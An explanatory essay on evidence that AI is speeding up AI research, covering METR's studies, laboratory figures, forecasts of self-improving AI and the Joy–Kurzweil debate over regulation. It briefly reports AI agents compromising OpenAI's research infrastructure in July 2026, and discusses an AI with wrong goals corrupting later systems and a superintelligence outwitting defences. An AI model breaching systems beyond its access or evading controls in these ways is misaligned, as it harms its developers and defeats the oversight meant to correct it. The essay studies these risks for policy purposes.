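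METR ran a second trial in late 2025 and measured a speed-up of 6 percent. By then some developers were reluctant to work without AI. METR (2026) reported that some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without it, and that one finished none of those tasks. Others struggled to record their hours because they did unrelated work while an agent ran. METR considers the central estimate a bad proxy for the real effect. The trial will understate the gain if the comparison leaves out the tasks that benefit most from AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* finds speed-ups between 5 and 25 percent, depending on the setting.

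Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, about how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. AI may let a researcher build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, for example, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median reported gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Under one wording, respondents put their gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027.

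These answers come from a convenience sample, and only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied. METR employees, who knew about the first trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Given the survey, a real improvement since 2025 is likely, but the results can't show whether the gain is 20 percent or 100 percent.

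### The laboratories' own figures

The most detailed account from inside a laboratory is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in June 2026. In May, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

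In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that the model Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would have without AI, though Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In a review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier staff survey was weak evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are poor at estimating such gains.

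Anthropic has objective tests of how well its models do AI development work. In one, it gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

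The test of research judgement needs more careful interpretation. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude took an unproductive detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model in November 2025 won 51 percent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

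Anthropic picked moments when the person had gone wrong, so the 64 percent figure does not mean the model has better judgement than a researcher. When the company repeated the test on 127 moments where the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is better evidence than either number, because every model was tested on the same moments.

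In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. As Gear Live (2026) points out, OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result. OpenAI's agents were doing about 3.1 workdays of work for every eight hours a researcher worked. According to Fortune (2026), the number of experiments per researcher in mid-August was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the company also had much more computing power by then, which makes it hard to tell how much the agents contributed. More than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention,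 and people still set the research priorities.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the success rates of OpenAI's agents generally rose between January and July in several categories of difficulty. Sorting tasks by difficulty matters because an overall rate can rise when only the mix of tasks changes. If a laboratory's agents complete 80 percent of easy tasks and 30 percent of hard ones, increasing the share of easy tasks from a fifth to half raises the overall success rate from 40 to 55 percent without any improvement in the agents. Even within a category, some of OpenAI's increase may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

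In October 2026, however, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt.

That finding is compatible with a large contribution from AI. If each improvement takes more work than the last, a laboratory may need a great deal of help from AI just to keep progressing at the same pace.

### Why more code need not mean faster progress

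A laboratory can produce much more code without learning much more about how to build AI. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate what Anthropic's eightfold increase in code implies for research output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, coding and their other work matter equally, and AI helps only with the coding, then in a standard economic model research output rises with the square root of the amount of code. Eight times the code would therefore give √8, or about 2.8, times the output.

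This estimate assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If AI has made Anthropic's code 1.8 times as long for the same function, the eightfold increase in code shrinks to 4.4-fold, and the gain in research output falls from 2.8 to 2.1 times. If half of the remaining code hardly matters, the gain is only 1.5 times. Kwa still thinks the gain from coding agents alone is probably more than twofold. Some colleagues at METR object to drawing so much from one number.

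AI often does low-value work that takes it little effort. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors at Anthropic a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But no company would have assigned someone to it for that long, so Anthropic did not gain four years of progress.

Even when researchers work faster, the steps that have not sped up still limit overall progress, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, for example, Claude wrote code faster than people could review it. Experiments also need chips. On one estimate that Kwa cites, researchers account for 55 percent of research progress and computing for 45 percent. Making researchers 2.8 times as fast would then speed up research overall by a factor of only 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8.

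Security problems can also slow AI development. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down the service that ran its training tasks. Help Net Security reports that reinforcement-learning training on the models OpenAI was preparing for release stopped for two weeks. Counts of code or completed tasks do not include such delays.

Agents also have much more trouble improving something that people have already worked on for a long time. The Decoder describes a METR test based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1 percent had cost about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, most of it spent on ideas that failed. Six AI models tried to improve the March 2026 record with a budget of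 up to $10,000, and added little. At the human rate, that budget would have bought only about 4 percent, so the test could not have revealed a large gain unless the agents were much cheaper than people. Still, it explains why Anthropic warns against treating its 52-fold result as a real training speed-up, since Anthropic's starting code left far more room for improvement.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

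The strongest evidence comes from measuring progress directly. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published a week later, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025.

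The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that since October 2025 the score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it found an acceleration of only 1.4 times. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later rise, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

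METR found that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, but that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. He adds that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it may not extend to messier work.

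Outsiders cannot properly check the conclusion or the 80 percent figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what to make of it. METR's judgement still deserves considerable weight because it took no payment.

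Anthropic's own statements had moved in the same direction. In April 2026 it said AI was well short of doubling its pace. In August it said publicly that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less definite in the private version of the August report, where it called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

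For AI to double the overall pace of progress, it has to make researchers far more than twice as productive. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Suppose that half of past progress came from more computing and half from better algorithms. If computing keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double, since ½ + 3 × ½ = 2. Better algorithms require researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of computing for experiments is unchanged, researchers have to get nine times as much done to triple the rate, because √9 = 3.

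Cotra estimates, allowing for uncertainty, that doubling the pace took a fourfold to ninefold gain from AI. Sustaining that pace takes a larger gain, because a faster laboratory also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so she puts the current gain at about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold. This agreement supports her calculation but doesn't strongly confirm it, because different assumptions would give a very different answer and people have overestimated their gains from AI before.

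### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

AI can double the pace of progress without causing runaway growth. Suppose that each unit of progress that people and chips produce lets AI add half a unit, which lets it add a quarter, and so on. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2, so progress is twice as fast but still depends on people and chips. It accelerates by itself only if each unit directly lets AI add more than one further unit.

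Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI had reached that point by combining their condition for self-sustaining acceleration with Epoch AI's index. In the data they used, a 1 percent increase in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. If software efficiency and research effort have grown at the same rate in the past, that gain must raise research effort by at least 1 percent to keep the acceleration going. A full point must therefore raise it by about 15 percent (1/0.065). For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. To meet the condition, Anthropic's research would have had to become 15 percent more productive when its staff switched models.

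Cunningham and colleagues compared this with the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company's model from February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), well below the 15 percent threshold.

They rightly call the calculation very rough. They have almost no direct evidence on how a gain in capability affects research. The fourfold gain is probably too high, and the employees who reported it were describing Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. The gain also applies only to people's work, while research effort includes computing too. If people account for half of research effort, a fourfold gain in their work only doubles the total, and each point adds 4.4 percent.

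The threshold is just as uncertain, because estimates differ on how fast software efficiency has grown relative to research effort. The table shows the gain per point that the same formula requires under different assumptions. The last row illustrates what happens if AI agents have made research effort grow faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain needed per point |
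|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 22% |

If efficiency grew tenfold, 9 percent per point would be enough to reach the threshold. AI would be much further from the threshold than originally calculated if research effort grew faster. Such faster growth is realistic, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that went to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

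Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and the 9 percent average includes a period when AI was of little use. The later self-reports fit this expectation. If the gain at Anthropic rose from fourfold in March to twelvefold in November, and its models improved at the index's recent pace, gaining nine points in that time, each point added about 13 percent. If the models improved faster, each point added less. The 13 percent figure also has every weakness of the self-reports, and again it leaves out computing. It suggests that AI is getting closer to the threshold, but not that it has crossed it.

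### Has any system improved itself alone?

Sceptics want evidence of more than faster research. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argued that no AI system had shown sustained, autonomous self-improvement. Attempts had produced modest gains that levelled off after a cycle or two. People had devised every major advance in AI architecture, chosen the goals and supplied the data.

Most of that was still true a year later. OpenAI's researchers decide which ideas to pursue and which systems to train. Anthropic's agents designed their own experiments but did not choose the problem. No company has reported an AI system that built a better successor by itself, let alone one whose successor did the same.

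El Louadi's evidence that progress was not accelerating holds up less well now, and some of it was weak from the start. One of his charts shows smooth progress from 2012 to 2025 with no upward bend. But he calculated the curve from the growth of computing power and a known relationship between computing power and model error, so it could not have shown a speed-up from better algorithms. Another chart shows yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on research rose. Scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so the gains had to shrink as models approached the maximum. METR has since found the kind of upward bend that El Louadi looked for, at least at Anthropic.

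No AI system improves itself without human help, which is a good reason to doubt claims that AI development no longer needs people. AI may still be speeding up research, because people and AI can do that together long before AI can do it alone.

### Forecasts

In a pilot study METR published in August 2025, forecasters estimated the chance that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing, would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance, and superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, gave it 8 percent. Epoch AI's index has risen by about the same number of points for each doubling of computing, so a score that rises twice as fast implies that effective compute is growing about twice as fast. METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic would put that one company well on the way to a threefold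 acceleration more than two years before the deadline. Forecasters who saw that result would probably give higher probabilities today.

In May 2026, Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028. As a cofounder of Anthropic, he has seen evidence that outsiders have not, but he also has a stake in the answer. OpenAI similarly aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

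METR's assessment led some people to expect this much sooner. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Similarly, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. He says the measured speed-up is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, but acknowledges that the estimates may be wrong or that bottlenecks may appear.

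Both extrapolations assume that each gain in capability will speed up research enough to bring the next gain sooner. Under the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, each point of capability would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent. The only figures near that level come from employees' estimates of their own speed.

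## What did Kurzweil conclude about regulation?

Kurzweil opposes bans on whole fields of technology. He would forbid only the most dangerous applications and wants governments to spend far more on defences. He set out this position in 2000 in reply to Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, who had accepted Kurzweil's forecast and concluded that people should give up some kinds of research.

### Joy's case for relinquishment

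Joy met Kurzweil at a conference in the autumn of 1998, and Kurzweil gave him part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Joy had thought of sentient robots as science fiction. He had expected chips to stop improving around 2010, until progress in building circuits from single molecules changed his mind. In his *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) wrote that computers would probably be a million times as powerful by 2030, enough for what Kurzweil envisioned.

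The passage in Kurzweil's manuscript that most troubled Joy was a quotation from Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. In it, Kaczynski argues that as machines come to make better decisions than people, people will leave more decisions to them, until society is so complex that only machines can run it and switching them off would be suicide. Joy thought Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning.

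Joy more broadly feared things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered germ, a molecule-sized robot or an intelligent machine could multiply. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy expected that individuals and small groups would need only knowledge to do comparable harm with genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) or robotics.

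Joy doubted that defences would work. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, had proposed a kind of immune system for the planet that would destroy runaway replicators, but Joy objected that it might attack living things instead. He thought the only realistic choice was "relinquishment", which meant holding back the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

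Joy's main precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. The weapons took enormous effort to create but were then easy for others to copy, so the United States was safer not developing them. A treaty banned them internationally in 1972. The precedent is weaker than Joy suggested, because the Soviet Union signed that treaty and, as Kurzweil points out in his 2005 book, was engineering new pathogens in the 1980s.

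Joy admitted that enforcement would be harder for technologies with commercial uses. Inspectors would have to check companies and online activity on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets, and scientists would have to report violations even at the risk of their careers. By his own argument, there is more reason to ban a dangerous technology if it requires only knowledge, but such a ban would also be harder to enforce because inspectors would have much less to look for.

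Joy's essay doesn't list what he wanted to forbid, and many readers thought he meant all of nanotechnology. Joy, by then a venture capitalist investing in nanotechnology, later told Kurzweil that he had never intended such a broad ban. As examples of what he did want to ban, he gave self-replicating nanotechnology and the publication of pathogens' gene sequences on the internet. He offered no equally specific proposal for AI.

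### Narrow limits and faster defences

In *Promise + Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed with Joy about the dangers. He wrote that in public debates he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought such technologies were impossible. Joy quotes him as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which still allows a nearly 50 percent chance of failure. Kurzweil wrote that their disagreement was about the "granularity" of relinquishment, meaning how much to give up.

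Kurzweil argued that broad bans would sacrifice enormous benefits. In the 2005 book, he blames activists for delaying golden rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A, by at least five years, while half a million children a year went blind from lack of the vitamin. He also writes that each year's delay in heart disease treatments causes a million American deaths. About that many Americans died of all heart and circulatory diseases each year at the time, so the figure assumes a complete cure. His point is still sound, because regulators hear much more about patients harmed by a new treatment than about patients who died waiting for one.

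He also thought broad bans were unenforceable. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), he told a congressional committee that nanotechnology was advancing on hundreds of fronts. He argued that stopping it would mean stopping nearly all technology, which only a totalitarian government could attempt. Even then, he said, work would continue underground. Terrorists and rogue states would keep their expertise, while responsible researchers would lose access to the tools they needed to develop defences.

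Kurzweil's claim that technology cannot be stopped is hard to reconcile with his complaints about delay. If, as he says, activists can delay a crop for five years and regulators can delay medical technologies for five to ten, then people can slow technology down. He could answer that they slow only particular products in particular countries and leave the worldwide trend intact. But a rule about self-improving AI might also need to slow only a few products.

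Kurzweil accepts what he calls "fine-grained relinquishment". He supports a Foresight Institute guideline against building machines that can replicate in the natural environment, though he would eventually make exceptions for defensive nanorobots and space probes. He also accepts temporary moratoriums if they are well defined and targeted. His model is the ten-month pause in gene-splicing research in the 1970s, which ended when scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar in California. By 2005, he and Joy held similar positions on specific measures. Both wanted to restrict self-replicating nanotechnology and keep the genomes of pathogens off the internet.

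They still differed about defence. Kurzweil urged Congress to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on it. He wanted drugs that work against many viruses, random blood tests to catch new pathogens early, and faster approval of treatments. He pointed out that people developing antidotes must submit them to the Food and Drug Administration, while terrorists don't submit their inventions for review.

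Kurzweil cited the SARS outbreak of 2003 as evidence that defences were improving. Researchers sequenced that virus in 31 days, and he says that HIV had taken fifteen years. Scientists actually published the HIV genome in 1985, two years after isolating the virus, so the improvement was real but much smaller than he claimed. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers published the genome within weeks of the first reported cases and the first vaccines reached the public within a year, but millions of people still died. Kurzweil had predicted that nanorobots would make antiviral defences fully effective in the 2020s, but no such nanorobots exist as of late 2026.

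### The comparison with computer viruses

Kurzweil's favourite example of successful defence is the response to computer viruses, self-replicating programs that people once feared would destroy computer networks. Defences improved with each new threat, and viruses remained mostly a nuisance. In 2000 he estimated the damage at much less than a tenth of 1 percent of the benefits of computers and networks, but did not say how he arrived at the figure. He added that the software industry had managed this with almost no regulation.

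Kurzweil replied to the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone by saying that this strengthens his case. Because the viruses aren't deadly, more people are willing to release them and society puts less effort into stopping them. He argued that a deadly threat would have fewer creators and meet a far stronger response.

But defenders against computer viruses can recover after a first attack succeeds. A virus infects some machines, and a security company studies a sample and protects other machines before the virus reaches them. This works only if the first attack is survivable and the company can distribute the defence quickly, before the damage has spread too far. A company can also replace a faulty software update within hours, whereas nobody can remove a vaccine from people's bodies. That difference may explain more of the software industry's success than the absence of regulation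 does.

Kurzweil's calculation about nanorobots shows how little time defenders might have. Suppose a nanorobot contains a million carbon atoms and can copy itself in 100 seconds. The living matter on Earth contains about 10⁴⁵ carbon atoms, so converting all of it would produce about 10³⁹ nanorobots, which requires about 130 doublings. The copying would take just over three and a half hours, but nanorobots travel so slowly that spreading around the globe would take weeks. If they first spread unnoticed, using only one carbon atom in every thousand trillion, they could then convert the rest in 50 more doublings, or less than an hour and a half.

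Kurzweil concludes that the defence would have to exist before the attack. Yet in the same chapter he expects a defence against nanorobots to develop even without a deliberate effort, because people would respond to each threat in turn, as they did with computer viruses. That would work only if the early threats were slow or weak enough to learn from.

The same problem arises with a single fast-improving AI system. Suppose defenders need three months to understand a new kind of attack and respond. In that time, the attacker's capability grows by 19 percent if it doubles every year, and eightfold if it doubles every month. Defenders with AI systems of similar ability that they could trust might respond fast enough to keep up. So the comparison is most convincing when many developers have systems at about the same level, and it weakens as one system gets further ahead of the rest.

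So far, known incidents have looked more like computer viruses. For example, OpenAI could recover from the breach it discovered in July 2026 because the AI agents responsible hadn't done anything irreversible.

In the 2005 book, Kurzweil calls his defences "inadequate" against an AI system more intelligent than people, arguing that a greater intelligence will always find a way around measures devised by a lesser one. His case for defence over prohibition therefore applies much better to biotechnology and nanotechnology than to the machine intelligence at the centre of his forecast.

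### Values and markets

Kurzweil relies mainly on human values to guide advanced AI. He expects AI to develop through many separate efforts and become part of society and eventually of people's brains, so it will reflect their values "because it will be us". He thinks a free market will help, since developers have to win customers at each step towards more capable AI. He concedes that the strategy is vague and not foolproof.

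The computer scientist Bill Hibbard asked whom Kurzweil meant by "us." In his *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard expected AI to reflect the values of the wealthy and powerful first, and everyone else's only if those people allowed it. He added that Kurzweil's reasoning would also justify leaving nuclear weapons unregulated, since people build and control those too.

Markets also provide little protection against runaway growth. Customers can refuse a product that works badly for them, but they have less reason to refuse one that harms somebody else. If a laboratory uses an AI system only to build the next one, customers never get to judge it.

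Even AI that follows its users' wishes could be dangerous. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is that superintelligence would confer power and make dangerous technologies easier to create. Joy had a similar fear in 2000. Kurzweil, by contrast, hopes in *The Promise and Peril of AI* (2024) that AI's powers will be "broadly distributed", so that its effects reflect the values of humanity as a whole. Broad distribution would keep a small elite from controlling AI, but it would also give more people the means to do harm.

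Kurzweil is more favourable towards government in the 2024 essay than in the earlier book. He finds it encouraging that the European Union has passed its AI Act and that 28 countries have pledged to prioritise safe AI development. He warns that military competition could lead countries to neglect safety. He still thinks it very difficult to usefully restrict any fundamental AI capability, partly because the same system can serve good and bad purposes. A drone that brings medicine to a hospital, for example, could later bring a bomb.

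Kurzweil writes that early regulation will inevitably contain mistakes, and that the key question is how quickly policymakers can learn from them. Under his own forecast, they would have less and less time to correct each mistake.

### The 2023 letter and later statements

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Kurzweil did not sign it. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models* (2023), he objected that "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague to be practical. He also argued that those who paused might fall far behind companies or countries that did not, and that a pause would hold back benefits in medicine, education and renewable energy. He said there was a "more tailored" way to address the signers' concerns but didn't describe it.

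Kurzweil's refusal to support the pause is consistent with his 2005 book, in which he accepted only well-defined moratoriums. Vagueness is the easiest of his objections to address, because a rule can specify a measurable threshold. The fear of falling behind is a strong reason not to pause alone, but a weaker one against an agreement that every leading developer joins and can verify. The lost benefits depend on the pause's length and scope. Scientists could have kept using GPT-4 for medical research during a six-month pause in training its successors.

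A brief web and news search found no statement by Kurzweil from 2025 or 2026 on pauses, bans or the regulation of self-improving AI. The latest evidence of his position is his 2023 letter and 2024 book, which don't address proposals made since then.

### One forecast, two policies

Joy and Kurzweil expected much the same technology at much the same time, and both thought it could end in catastrophe. Their disagreement shows that the forecast alone supports neither relinquishment nor its rejection. Suppose a catastrophe would cost L and has probability p without a ban and q with one, while the ban itself costs C in lost benefits. The ban is worthwhile if

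(p − q)L > C.

Kurzweil's forecast mostly concerns p, the probability of catastrophe without a ban. Joy thought a ban would make the probability, q, much smaller than p. Kurzweil thought a broad ban would drive research underground and make q larger than p. If he was right, the ban would do harm even if it had no other drawbacks.

They disagree partly about whether defence can keep pace. If it can, p is already low and a ban would add little. Kurzweil has reasonable grounds for optimism about defending against computer viruses and some for optimism about disease, but he says he has no reliable defence against hostile superintelligence.

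They also disagree about whether governments can enforce restraint. Kurzweil's objection is weaker for today's leading AI systems than it was for nanotechnology, because training them takes huge numbers of chips and a lot of money. A terrorist group could not train one in secret, but a rival government might. As algorithms improve, smaller organisations will also be able to build systems that only the largest companies can build now.

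The harm from delay depends partly on facts, such as how many patients would die waiting for a treatment, and partly on what people want from the future. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the singularity was the goal of our civilization, so for him even a safe delay would be a serious loss. Joy thought that people who moved their minds into machines might lose their humanity, so he would not have counted postponing that as a loss.

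## Is a possible runaway a good enough reason to regulate?

Joy and Kurzweil disagreed about how to govern machines they both expected. Legislators today do not know whether AI progress will run away. They may still have reason to act, as people do when they insure houses that will probably never burn down. But insurers have records of how often houses burn, and nobody has such a record for runaway AI.

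### Four premises

The case for acting now has four premises:

1. AI progress has a non-negligible chance of becoming a runaway.
2. A runaway would outpace rules that governments wrote after it began.
3. It could cause grave and irreversible harm.
4. A rule adopted now would reduce that harm at an acceptable cost.

None of them requires unbounded growth. For the first, it is enough that AI speeds up its own development for a few years before something stops it. Cunningham and colleagues do not think the feedback can sustain an acceleration yet, but find it is getting stronger.

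The second premise compares the speed of AI progress with that of lawmaking. Ord thinks self-improving AI would probably speed up the creation of risks more than it would speed up safety research or society's ability to respond. Bigger jumps between models would also leave fewer chances to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. The premise is weakened by the fact that governments can act within days in an obvious emergency, as many did in early 2020. But they cannot inspect laboratories at short notice without inspectors and a right of entry. The premise is therefore a clearer reason to prepare those powers early than to set detailed limits early.

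The third premise depends on whether the effects of a runaway would last. Ord suggests that a single AI system with the wrong goals could deliberately corrupt every system that came after it. A laboratory a few months ahead of its rivals could also turn that lead into a lasting one. Both harms would remain after growth levelled off. In *Irreversibility*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2010) notes that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only forwards. He distinguishes the loss of future options from the loss of something unique, and a runaway could cause both.

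The fourth premise has to be tested separately for each rule. Ord's possible restrictions range from careful monitoring and meaningful human control to limits on how much capability can grow each month, forced pauses at set capability levels, and bans on some methods. A person could accept the first three premises and still reject every one of these restrictions as useless or too burdensome.

### Weak and strong precaution

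The precautionary principle is the best-known guide to acting on incomplete evidence. Governments adopted a weak version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. In the Wingspread Declaration of 1998, a group of scientists, officials and activists went further, saying that the proponents of a possibly harmful activity should bear the burden of proof.

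In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) accepts the weak version of the principle as a truism but rejects the strong version because it would forbid every option, including inaction, which also carries risks. Neither the developers of self-improving AI nor the supporters of a ban can prove that their choice is safe, since a ban might delay a cure for a disease or leave the field to a less careful country.

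Sunstein thinks the strong version of the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They dislike losing what they have more than missing a gain, and they notice dangers that come easily to mind. Films have made rebellious machines easy to imagine, for example. The same habit can lead people to dismiss a runaway, since none has ever happened.

Sunstein cites the law professor Richard Stewart, who distinguished four versions of the principle. The last column of the table gives an AI example of each.

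| Version | General rule | Possible rule for self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty about harm does not rule out regulation | Legislators may act before anyone has proved that a runaway will happen |
| Margin of safety | Keep the activity below the level at which people have found or predicted harm | Cap the amount of AI research that runs without human review |
| Best available technology | Require the best safeguards unless proponents show that there is no appreciable risk | Require the best available security and monitoring |
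| Prohibitory | Ban the activity unless proponents show that there is no appreciable risk | Ban AI systems that design their successors |

For the weak version, Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify public disclosure, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. The measured acceleration at Anthropic seems enough to justify disclosure, but controls would also need evidence that the speed is dangerous.

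### Worst cases and bad timing

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) later gave three reasons for taking extra precautions against the very worst outcomes. People sometimes underestimate the value of avoiding a small chance of an enormous loss. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now but bring benefits only in the distant future. And sometimes nobody can assign a probability to the worst case, a situation economists call uncertainty rather than risk.

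The maximin rule chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, without using probabilities. It doesn't help much here, because human extinction may be the worst outcome of both permitting self-improving AI and banning it. A ban could lead to extinction if a secret military programme then built the AI with fewer safeguards.

In his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, the American judge Richard Posner used probabilities even when nobody knew how likely a disaster was. He divided what the government spent on preventing the disaster by the damage it would do, which gives the probability that the spending implies. Readers can then ask whether the real probability is likely to be higher or lower.

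Timing a rule is also difficult. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a new technology but cannot foresee its harms, and by the time they can see the harms, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. He recommended decisions that are easy to correct. A runaway would make the dilemma worse by leaving less time between the stage when harms cannot be foreseen and the stage when the technology is hard to change.

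### A break-even calculation

Posner's method needs an extra term, because few rules remove a risk completely. A rule is worth adopting if

p × q × D > c,

where p is the chance of disaster without the rule, q is the share of the expected harm that the rule averts, D is the damage and c is the cost of the rule. This is the earlier inequality about bans in another form, except that q now stands for a share of the harm instead of a probability.

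All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year. A monitoring programme costs $1 billion and averts 1 percent of the harm. It pays if

p > $1 billion / (0.01 × $100 trillion) = 0.1 percent.

A ban costs $5 trillion, mostly in lost benefits, and averts half the harm. It pays if

p > $5 trillion / (0.5 × $100 trillion) = 10 percent.

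The table shows the expected gain or loss from each measure.

| Chance of disaster | Monitoring | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −$0.9 billion | −$5.0 trillion |
| 1% | +$9 billion | −$4.5 trillion |
| 5% | +$49 billion | −$2.5 trillion |
| 20% | +$199 billion | +$5.0 trillion |

Someone who puts the chance of a runaway at 0.5 percent and someone who puts it at 9 percent should both support the monitoring and oppose the ban, so they don't have to settle their disagreement first.

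The p in this sum is the chance of a disaster, which is lower than the chance of a runaway. If the chance of a runaway is 20 percent and one runaway in twenty ends in disaster, p is 1 percent. Forecasts of faster AI progress are therefore not estimates of p, although people sometimes use them that way.

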